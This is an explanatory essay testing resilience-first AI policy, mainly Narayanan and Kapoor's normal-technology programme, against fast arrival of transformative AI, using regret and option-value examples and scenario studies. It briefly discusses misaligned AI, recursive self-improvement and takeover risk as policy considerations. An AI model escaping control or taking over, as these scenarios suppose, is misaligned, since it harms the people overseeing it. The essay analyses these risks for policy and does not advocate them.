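# Would resilience-first AI policies hold up if transformative AI arrives within a few years?

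## What resilience-first policy proposes, and which parts are called no-regret

Resilience-first policy for artificial intelligence (AI) puts building society's resilience ahead of limiting who may build or obtain powerful systems. Resilience here means a society's capacity, built in advance, to limit, absorb and recover from harm. Supporters want governments to harden computer networks, screen orders for dangerous biological material, make companies report accidents, and help people put AI to good use. They say most of these measures are worthwhile however AI develops, so governments can start on them before settling how fast it will develop.

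Experts disagree most about how quickly transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. It might arrive within about five years (the fast case) or only over decades (the slow case). The best-known resilience programme comes from two researchers who expect the slow case, which leaves open whether it would hold up in the fast one.

### The normal-technology view

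Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They use "normal" broadly enough to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any human). They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a forecast, and a recommendation. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The forecast is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it.

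The forecast rests on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product well. Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric dynamos gained little at first. The productivity gains took nearly forty years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is even slower in safety-critical work. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases; one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this keep institutions cautious, and that regulators enforce the caution. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used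 generative AI, though their use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the normal-technology thesis to the claim that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of decisions separates a new capability from its effects on society. Because people can intervene at each decision, it concludes, the speed of progress in the laboratories matters less than it seems to.

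Phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, is an example. Writing a persuasive email is harmless in itself, and the request may not reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, and expect little from teaching the model to refuse. They believe these defences would also protect against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user.

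### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience as a way to govern technology has a history in legal scholarship. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sorted methods of governance by whether they act before or after harm and whether they let the technology go ahead in the meantime. Risk analysis acts beforehand and lets the technology go ahead. For example, officials estimate the danger of a new chemical from laboratory tests and reduce it to an acceptable level. Precaution also acts beforehand, but it holds a technology back until someone shows that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply it to experiments that make a flu virus more contagious. Liability acts afterwards by making whoever caused the damage pay, as after a crash between self-driving cars.

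Resilience also takes effect after something has gone wrong, though people prepare it in advance, and it lets the technology go ahead. It includes monitoring, redundant systems, stockpiles and kill switches. Resilience means both limiting the damage and recovering quickly. When a storm hits a resilient power company, few homes lose electricity, and the company quickly reconnects those that do.

Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example of a technology best suited to resilience because they judged the danger from superintelligence to be "diffuse and distant", too remote to justify giving up AI's benefits. They also granted that the case for acting in advance is much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible. Someone who thinks the danger is near could accept their whole framework and still choose precaution.

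Narayanan and Kapoor adopted the four-way scheme and agreed that advance methods suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. But they broadened resilience to combine advance and after-the-fact methods, with governments acting before harm occurs so that they can limit the damage when it does. Resilience in this sense also aims to make shocks less likely to cause harm at all. A shock could be a sudden jump in what attackers can do, the theft of a company's model, or the release of a new open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

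Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, a term familiar from nuclear arms control that they use for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open weights. They concede that such limits would be an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" step if AI were going to become superintelligent, because governments could then watch a handful of actors closely.

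"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states can easily afford to train one, and the cost keeps falling. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. The paper also argues that nonproliferation makes society more fragile while it lasts. When many applications run on the same model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that has relied on keeping models scarce has little other protection if one leaks. And if only a few companies hold the best models, only their employees have the deep access that safety research needs.

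Limits on access may still be useful. If they delay a dangerous capability by a year and defenders use that year to prepare, limits and resilience work together. The objection is strongest against a government that restricts access and then neglects everything else.

### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government can compromise between their view and the superintelligence view, because a defence against one future may make the other worse. Central control over AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and wealth if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Spreading AI widely would avoid that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They also refuse to weigh the two futures by probability, because they see no class of similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate the probabilities.

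Advocates of resilience-first policy want policymakers to prefer robust measures, meaning those that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. A policy is called no-regret if it meets this standard whether transformative AI arrives quickly or slowly. The standard is modest, because a no-regret policy can be worth adopting and still not be enough on its own, just as a smoke alarm is worth buying even though it does not put out fires.

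They sort the resilience measures that various people have proposed for AI into four groups and attach the no-regret label to three of them.

| Group | Examples | What Narayanan and Kapoor claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting a free press, equitable labour markets and other foundations of democracy | No-regret |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation, public AI literacy | No-regret |
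| Direct defences | Early warning systems, defences against identified risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, reporting of adverse events | No-regret |
| Competition and openness | Open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, several regulators in place of one | Helps if AI is normal; might make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

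The reasoning varies slightly between rows. Modern societies suffer many shocks besides AI, so a healthy press and a fair labour market are useful even if AI falls short of expectations. Expertise and research help a government respond even if Narayanan and Kapoor have, as they put it, "been wrong about the present or future impact of AI". Direct defences address particular dangers, and the capacity-building measures are largely meant to make those defences work.

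Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the no-regret label to measures that promote competition and openness. They write that fostering open-source AI would help to govern a normal technology but would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They advise policymakers to "cautiously pursue" these measures too for now, while becoming better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

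The boundary between the groups is blurry. Encouraging software developers to use AI to find flaws in their own code counts as no-regret, but making AI widely available for defence does not, even though it is hard to do much of one without some of the other. The difference presumably depends on how broad the access is, since a supervised account for a hospital's security team is far more limited than a file that anyone can download. Resilience-first policy also includes some regulation of AI companies. The no-regret groups contain transparency requirements, which are ex-ante rules, meaning legal duties that apply before any harm has occurred.

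Narayanan and Kapoor treat promoting AI adoption separately, as a way to realise AI's benefits, and call it no-regret only where the adopters are defenders. They worry that the benefits may never arrive, because so many obstacles stand between a capable model and a useful service. They want governments to pay for what AI use depends on, such as training, open public data and a reliable electricity grid. They also want rules that remove uncertainty, as the 2000 US law on electronic signatures did for online commerce. Finally, they want governments to strengthen safety nets, compensate people who lose out to automation, and consider taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism.

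They want the state to balance speed and caution in its own use of AI. New York City launched an inadequately tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But if a government waits too long, private firms may end up doing its work with less accountability.

### The opposing camp and the common ground

The most developed opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* also appeared in April 2025. Its members set out their objections later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected AI systems to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, doing the research that produces better AI systems, and to gain abilities that would make the normal-technology forecasts irrelevant.

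Slow adoption by hospitals does not reassure these critics. In their view the boldest adopters set the pace, and the most important are AI companies, the government and the military. No particular obstacle stops an AI company from using its newest model for its own research. Even in medicine, they note, one study found 76 percent of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their institutions. That figure is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it first appears, because checking a treatment plan with a chatbot does not reorganise a hospital. The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI inside a laboratory would bypass most of the speed limits in the normal-technology account.

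The disagreement is narrower on policy. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" and lists transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation as shared aims, all of which belong to the no-regret groups. Its members object to the argument against nonproliferation. They compare the issue to sanctions, arguing that a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after a large attack would rather deal with a few big banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also deny wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving corporate AI alone. They expect the companies' own systems to become dangerous long before open ones do, and would aim regulation and treaties at the companies' systems.

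The bank example concerns a government's ability to act on suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind everyone else's ability to cope when central action fails or never comes. A society could be strong in one of these abilities and weak in the other.

Some people who do not share the normal-technology premise also support resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, rejects the premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down is most dangerous for defenders if AI is abnormal. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy and considers superintelligent systems among the possibilities.

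In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term without finding any.

Several of their agreements are forecasts. Both camps expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon, to go on failing at some mundane tasks such as booking a flight, and to matter at least as much as the internet. Both thought its spread through the economy would stay fairly gradual until the arrival of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), their term for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and cheaper. The rest bear on policy:

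- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build the technical expertise to follow what AI can do and where people are using it.
- The diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good, which is no reason for "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".
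- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, remains unsolved. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep other defences in place.
- Rapid gains in AI capability behind closed doors would be dangerous, and governments should be on the lookout for them.

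The camps also agreed on what would end the normal period. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all", and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone and needs a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Narayanan kept the condition in a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He said he takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

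The joint list leaves out the most contested items, including open model releases, competition among developers and nonproliferation. The signatories also did not agree that the listed measures would be enough. The AI Futures members consider alignment indispensable because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other controls to provide much of the protection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete US federal action even on the shared measures.

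The fast case needs testing now because the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff will arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast-takeoff scenarios and saw no need to work through one, so they did not base their no-regret label on such a test.

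Three questions apply to every policy in the programme. The first is whether it still helps if transformative AI arrives within about five years. This is the no-regret claim itself, and a measure could fail it by coming too late to matter or by making things worse. The second is whether the policy is enough, since a good early warning system may alert a government to a danger it has no means to stop. The third is whether the policy can be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor advise readiness to change course on competition and openness, which assumes that reversal will be possible. But they also note that once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can control how much further it spreads.

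## How to test a policy against several possible futures

Testing a policy for both the fast and the slow case means comparing its results in two futures, only one of which will happen. Decision theorists and economists have standard methods for this, most of which start from a table with a row for each choice, a column for each future, and a number in each cell for how well that choice turns out in that future.

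Suppose a government must decide whether a company may release a powerful open-weight model. It can allow the release now, wait a year and then decide, or forbid it permanently. The scores in this invented example are chosen for easy arithmetic, with zero for never releasing the model. In the slow case, the model is useful, and releasing it scores 10 points now or 7 after a year's delay. In the fast case, a release does 100 points of damage and nobody can recall the model. The example assumes this damage, and the reasons for expecting it would have to come from the real dispute over open models. It also assumes that a government that waits will recognise the fast case within the year and then forbid the release.

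| Choice | Payoff, slow case | Payoff, fast case | Regret, slow case | Regret, fast case | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Regret

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that comes. In the slow case, the best choice is to release now, which earns 10 points. Waiting earns 7, for a regret of 3, and never releasing has a regret of 10. In the fast case, the best possible score is 0, so releasing now has a regret of 100 and the other two choices have none.

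The minimax regret rule is to pick the choice whose worst regret is smallest. Here that is waiting, with a worst regret of 3. The rule goes back to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). An older, more pessimistic rule, associated with Abraham Wald, compares only the worst payoffs, so waiting and never releasing tie at 0. Minimax regret favors waiting because never releasing gives up 10 points if the slow case comes.

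RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a planning method called robust decision-making that often uses regret in this way. Analysts test a proposed policy in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They look for the conditions under which it does badly, revise the policy, and test it again. Officials learn when the policy fails and can judge for themselves how plausible those conditions are. The method works well for problems like water supply, where engineers can model how rainfall and demand affect a reservoir. It is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a comparable model of how a policy changes AI's effects on society.

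### The value of waiting

A government willing to put a probability, *p*, on the fast case can compare averages instead. Releasing now is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, or 10 − 110*p*. Waiting is worth 7 − 7*p*. Releasing now has the higher average only if *p* is below 3/103, or about 2.9 percent.

If the only alternative were a permanent ban, releasing now would be the better choice whenever *p* was below 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, release would average 4.5 points and a ban 0, so a government with only those two options would release the model. Waiting is worth 6.65 points, which is 2.15 more than releasing now. This difference is the option value of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

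The idea comes from the economics of conservation. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by the French economist Claude Henry the same year showed that planners are too inclined to develop wild land at once if they ignore the chance of learning more about its value. The OECD textbook chapter *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government could either clear for farming now, losing the option to preserve it, or leave standing until it learns more. If the government waits and the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic material, preserving it is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If the material turns out to be worth little, preserving the forest is worth only 60, but the government can still clear it for 140.

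Waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is hard to undo, and the government will know more later. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the example, the government would simply lose 3 points if it waited a year and nobody investigated anything.

The argument for waiting also depends on where the knowledge comes from. The calculations in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, either with time or from a separate research programme. That assumption is reasonable for a lake but less safe for AI, because a release can itself be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that open models help outside researchers study risks, while closed models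 may make it easier to monitor how people use them. If a government would learn much more from a release than from a year of waiting, the argument for waiting is weaker.

### Late warnings and costly delays

The example assumed that the warning always comes in time. Suppose instead that, in the fast case, it comes too late with probability *m*. The government then approves the release after its year of waiting, and the damage follows anyway. Waiting now has an average payoff of −100*m* in the fast case, and releasing now beats waiting if *p* is below

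3 / (3 + 100(1 − *m*)).

With a perfect warning (*m* = 0), this threshold is 2.9 percent, as before. If half the warnings come too late (*m* = 0.5), it rises to 3/53, or about 5.7 percent. Poor warnings also strengthen the case for a permanent ban. At *m* = 0.5, a ban beats waiting once the probability of the fast case exceeds about 12 percent. Once *m* passes 0.7, waiting is never the best choice on average, however likely the fast case is, and the government should either release the model or ban it.

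Minimax regret is even more sensitive to bad warnings. The average regret from waiting in the fast case is 100*m*, while the worst regret from a ban stays at 10. A ban therefore has the smaller worst regret once warnings fail more than one time in ten, so waiting is a sound policy only for a government that can rely on its warnings.

Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. Arrow, Fisher and Henry worried about building too soon, but Fisher and Hanemann considered cases where failing to act does the damage. In their example, nutrients pollute a lake. If the pollution goes on too long, another species may replace the trout, which then never recover even after the water is clean. Controlling the pollution early keeps more options open, because the government can relax the controls later if the danger proves exaggerated.

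Something similar could be true of an open model. Suppose that defenders need it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally capable systems of their own. Keep the slow-case payoffs, but let releasing now cost 20 points in the fast case and waiting cost 50. Releasing now then beats waiting in both columns, 10 against 7 and −20 against −50, so it wins at every probability. A permanent ban would presumably be at least as bad as waiting, since the defenders would never get the model at all. (If a ban somehow still scored 0, it would beat releasing now once the fast case was more likely than one in three.)

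Both versions of the example make the same assumptions about the date. Two officials could agree on when transformative AI will arrive and still want opposite policies, because one thinks delay prevents damage in the fast case and the other thinks it adds to the damage. A better forecast would not settle their dispute, which may be more about whether delay helps or harms than about the date. They would need evidence about what attackers and defenders do with such models.

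A study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, cited in the OECD chapter, found that uncertainty did justify preserving more of the forest. But this mattered considerably less than settling ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. There are few other estimates, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests getting the payoffs roughly right before refining the option value.

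### Harmless, robust, sufficient, reversible

The word "good" can hide several different claims about a policy. Four of them are easy to confuse.

A policy is *harmless* if it leaves society no worse off than doing nothing, whichever future comes. Calling a policy "no-regret" means only that it is harmless, which conflicts with Savage's use of "regret". Never releasing the model scores 0 in both columns of the first table, so it counts as a no-regret policy, but it has a regret of 10 in his sense in the slow case because the government passed up a better option.

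From here on, *robust* describes a policy that does nearly as well as the best available choice in every future considered. This is stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word, which also covers policies that are merely harmless. Waiting is robust in the first table because it is never more than 3 points behind the best choice.

A policy is *sufficient* in a given future if it reduces the danger to a level people can accept. Regret doesn't measure this, because it only compares the available choices with each other. If every choice in the fast column had a loss between 80 and 100 points, the choice with a loss of 80 would have no regret and still be a disaster.

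A policy is *reversible* if a government can withdraw it later without unacceptable losses and before it has done much of its harm. Reversibility is a matter of degree. A cleared forest, for example, may grow back and look much as it did but be ecologically different. A government can repeal a reporting rule in a few months, but it cannot recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

A policy can have some of these properties and lack others. A public course on spotting deepfakes is probably harmless and easy to stop, but nobody would expect it to be sufficient against an automated cyberattack. A permanent open release might turn out well in every future and still be impossible to undo. Irreversibility matters only when the choice might be wrong.

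### Which tests work without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put probabilities on the two futures, and would say that nobody has a usable value for *p*. AI risk has no counterpart to the accident records that car insurers use to set prices, or to the exact models available in poker. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

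Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the rest of the calculation. They argue that it is uncertain whether a policy will help or harm, and by how much, and that people with different moral views disagree widely about how bad human extinction would be. They see no clear way to quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They want governments to prefer policies that people with a wide range of values can accept.

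If they are right, expected value is unusable, but several other tests remain at least partly intact:

- If one choice is better than another in every future, as releasing now is better than waiting in the second version of the example, probabilities are irrelevant. It is enough to rank the choices within each column.
- Minimax regret needs payoffs but no probabilities, and often the payoffs can be rough. In the first table, waiting has the smallest worst regret as long as a release in the fast case does more than 3 points of damage, so nobody has to defend the figure of 100.
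- A break-even calculation asks only whether the fast case is more or less likely than some threshold. A dispute between 10 and 50 percent makes no difference if the threshold is 2.9 percent. A dispute between 1 and 10 percent does.
- The size of an option value depends on probabilities, but the reason for preferring reversible steps does not. While people expect to learn more, flexibility is worth something.

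The no-regret test also needs no probabilities, since it depends only on whether a policy's effect in each future is good or bad. But Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection applies to it in full, because nobody can judge a policy harmless without knowing the direction of its effects. They are still confident enough about the direction to judge three groups of measures harmless. That confidence seems reasonable for a measure such as protecting whistleblowers.

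Choosing which futures to include as columns also involves judging how likely they are. Minimax regret counts a far-fetched disaster as much as a probable one if both are in the table, and ignores any future left out. A government that tests its policies only against futures in which transformative AI arrives slowly is in effect assigning zero probability to a fast arrival, without having to defend that estimate.

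Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that research can resolve from uncertainty about future events. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war would be different, because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same group as the asteroid, as a risk that research might show to be zero. If they are right, learning more before committing to a policy has option value. The people who take misalignment most seriously could accept that argument too, provided the research finishes before transformative AI arrives.

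### A test on real proposals

*AI Preparedness* (2026), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies this kind of test to actual policies. The centre started with over forty options for Europe, drawn partly from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), and looked for those that do well in five scenarios. In "Plateau", progress slows and AI spreads widely. In "Big AI", a few firms dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China compete, and in "Diplomacy", a serious incident or strong evidence of danger brings governments to negotiate. In "Takeoff", AI systems fully automate their own research and development. Takeoff is the closest to the fast case, though it is defined by this feedback loop rather than by a particular date.

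Seven of the centre's staff scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their top ten. The centre kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. These are some of the verdicts:

| Option | In Takeoff | In Plateau |
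|---|---|---|
| AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure | Critical | Valuable, as a cheap defence against scattered threats |
| More AI experts inside government | Essential | Valuable, though less is at stake |
| Basic research on AI safety | Essential, and needed before capabilities jump | Valuable, less urgent |
| Tax systems that can survive mass automation | Critical | Less urgent |
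| Partnerships with countries such as the UK, Japan and India | Moderate, because diplomacy may be too slow | Valuable |
| Making European industry indispensable to AI supply chains | Less relevant, because automation may bypass it | Useful |

The centre calls eight of the twenty options critical or essential in Takeoff. Several of these, including expertise in government, safety research and AI for defenders, are also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, which gives some support to the no-regret claim.

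The centre's test provides weaker support than it seems to, because it assessed policies by their effect on Europe's strategic position rather than on the world's safety. The centre rates new zones for AI data centres as critical in the Takeoff scenario because Europe would need its own computing power. A test for harm would also have to consider whether more computing power makes a takeoff faster.

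The centre also judges each measure as if it were already in place, so a measure can do well in the Takeoff column even if it would arrive after the takeoff. The centre acknowledges that Europe could not build the necessary capacity during a takeoff. Building it beforehand could also take years, since permits for European data centres can take more than 48 months and the EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The centre also considers unifying Europe's capital markets essential in Takeoff, but rates it low on political feasibility and high on difficulty.

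An option was flagged as potentially controversial if at least three scorers saw a serious downside in some scenario or thought its value depended heavily on which future came. A flag did not lead to rejection. Unfortunately, the published study does not name the flagged options, which a reader checking the no-regret label would want to see first.

The centre describes its scores as indicative expert judgements that leave out how the options affect one another. Yet it advises adopting the whole package, warning that its institute for AI research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would need the new data-centre zones, and that partial implementation "doesn't deliver partial results". If that is true, a government could learn little from the individual scores about what it would get by adopting half the list.

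The centre also left out options that were highly specific to one scenario or faced prohibitive political barriers. This makes sense in a search for robust policies, but it excludes any drastic measure that would help only in Takeoff. The study therefore cannot show whether the remaining twenty options would be enough in that scenario.

### When no-regret measures are not enough

In his March 2025 newsletter piece *What if the timelines are correct?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the policies he had been advocating because they were useful whether powerful AI came soon or late. These minimal "no regret" actions, as he called them, were independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. He then considered whether they would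 be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!"

Some items on the list are open to dispute. More chips and electricity might also speed up a dangerous race, and companies like Anthropic need to buy both. But Clark's conclusion goes against his own earlier advocacy, and it does not depend on every item being harmless.

For very short timelines, he considered three stronger actions, all of which he expected to regret if AI came later. Companies could adopt security so strict that it would make working there miserable and slow research. Governments could require outside testing before any model's release, which would cause friction and a political backlash. People worried about a particular misuse could publicise or even demonstrate it, which might give someone the idea or, if nothing happened, lead the public to ignore later warnings.

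A government that accepts only no-regret measures would reject all three, but one that uses minimax regret might not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that very strict security loses 5 points in the slow case and gains 60 in the fast one. Adopting it risks a regret of 5, and doing without it risks a regret of 60. Minimax regret therefore favors it, even though it fails the no-regret test. Fire insurance can be worth buying for the same reason, although most buyers never need it. No-regret measures are a sensible place to start because they need the least agreement, but a government that stopped there would be relying on the slow case happening.

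*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a middle way, in which governments build the capacity to regulate before deciding whether to use it.

How far to go beyond no-regret measures depends on how much weight the fast case deserves. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against planning for any single date. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years ahead and about a one in five chance within five years. The AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. But even a one in five chance is far above the 2.9 and 5.7 percent thresholds in the first version of the example. Someone with Ord's long median would therefore not release the model now, assuming a release in the fast case would do as much harm as the example supposes. They would wait if the warning was reliable, and prefer a permanent ban if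 half the warnings came too late.

Ord warns policymakers against two responses to uncertainty. One is to choose a date that suits them on the grounds that experts consider it credible, like a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only after the events have begun, when only the bluntest responses are left. This is the late-warning problem from the example. A government may well learn in time whether a danger is real, but not when it will arrive.

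He thinks governments should hedge more against the early arrival of transformative AI, but he also defends slow projects. If there is a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, a project that takes five years to produce results still keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Slow resilience measures, such as training a generation of specialists, would keep the same share. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts should discount these measures much more heavily.

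Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the weight of a scenario should depend on both its probability and what effort can achieve in it. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some people favour preparing for the earliest date because few others are doing so and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But an early date leaves less time to spend money well, train people or understand the problem. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future it protects is likely to go well in other respects. A very fast transition might leave a handful of people in control of almost everything, while a late one might give authoritarian governments more influence.

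The note gives two estimates, one from each author, of how well the future would go if there were no takeover. Both are highest for 2035, at about 30 to 50 percent above 2027. On those figures, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in 2035 is worth about as much as preventing 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, while funders should focus closer to 2035. It also concludes that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should plan for ten years or more.

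Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the estimates support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. For 2027, one author put the chance that people with good enough values would end up with power at 57 percent, and the other put it at 16 percent. They call several of their numbers illegible guesses and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. They consider the general point more important than the figures, and it applies fairly well to governments. Officials should judge a measure they can finish within a year or two mainly by what it does if transformative AI arrives soon, while a measure that needs a decade can only be justified by its effects in futures where transformative AI is at least a decade away.

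## The race between spreading capabilities and building defences

Whether a defence can be ready in time depends on how long it takes attackers to get a dangerous AI capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a strategy against misuse based on that interval. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people.

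Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and require safeguards so that malicious actors never obtain such AI. She sees some use for all three measures, but thinks a serious attempt to stop the spread indefinitely would fail and would take away much of people's freedom. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a milder case for adaptation, arguing that controlling who gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and proposing adaptation as a complement to such controls.

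### From first warning to free download

Toner calls this window the adaptation buffer, the time between clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It begins when somebody can foresee the capability. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. If each new model completes more of the steps, evaluators can tell that one will probably complete the whole attack soon.

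The capability then appears in the best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, so developers can watch for misuse and ban accounts. The price falls as other developers match the result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared pairs of models by their cost on security tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. The buffer ends once the weights are public, because users can then remove the safeguards.

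Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when she wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to start work.

### Why some limits decay

Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best AI systems at any given time, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Training frontier systems costs more each year, so a government that wants to follow progress towards the most powerful AI can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A fixed capability may be extremely expensive to reach at first, but the cost of reaching it again drops quickly.

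Toner illustrates the difference with uranium. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She says that an AI capability that requires a world-class cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate of a year or less.

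Export controls on chips can reduce the number of actors able to assemble hundreds of thousands of them, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips at home.

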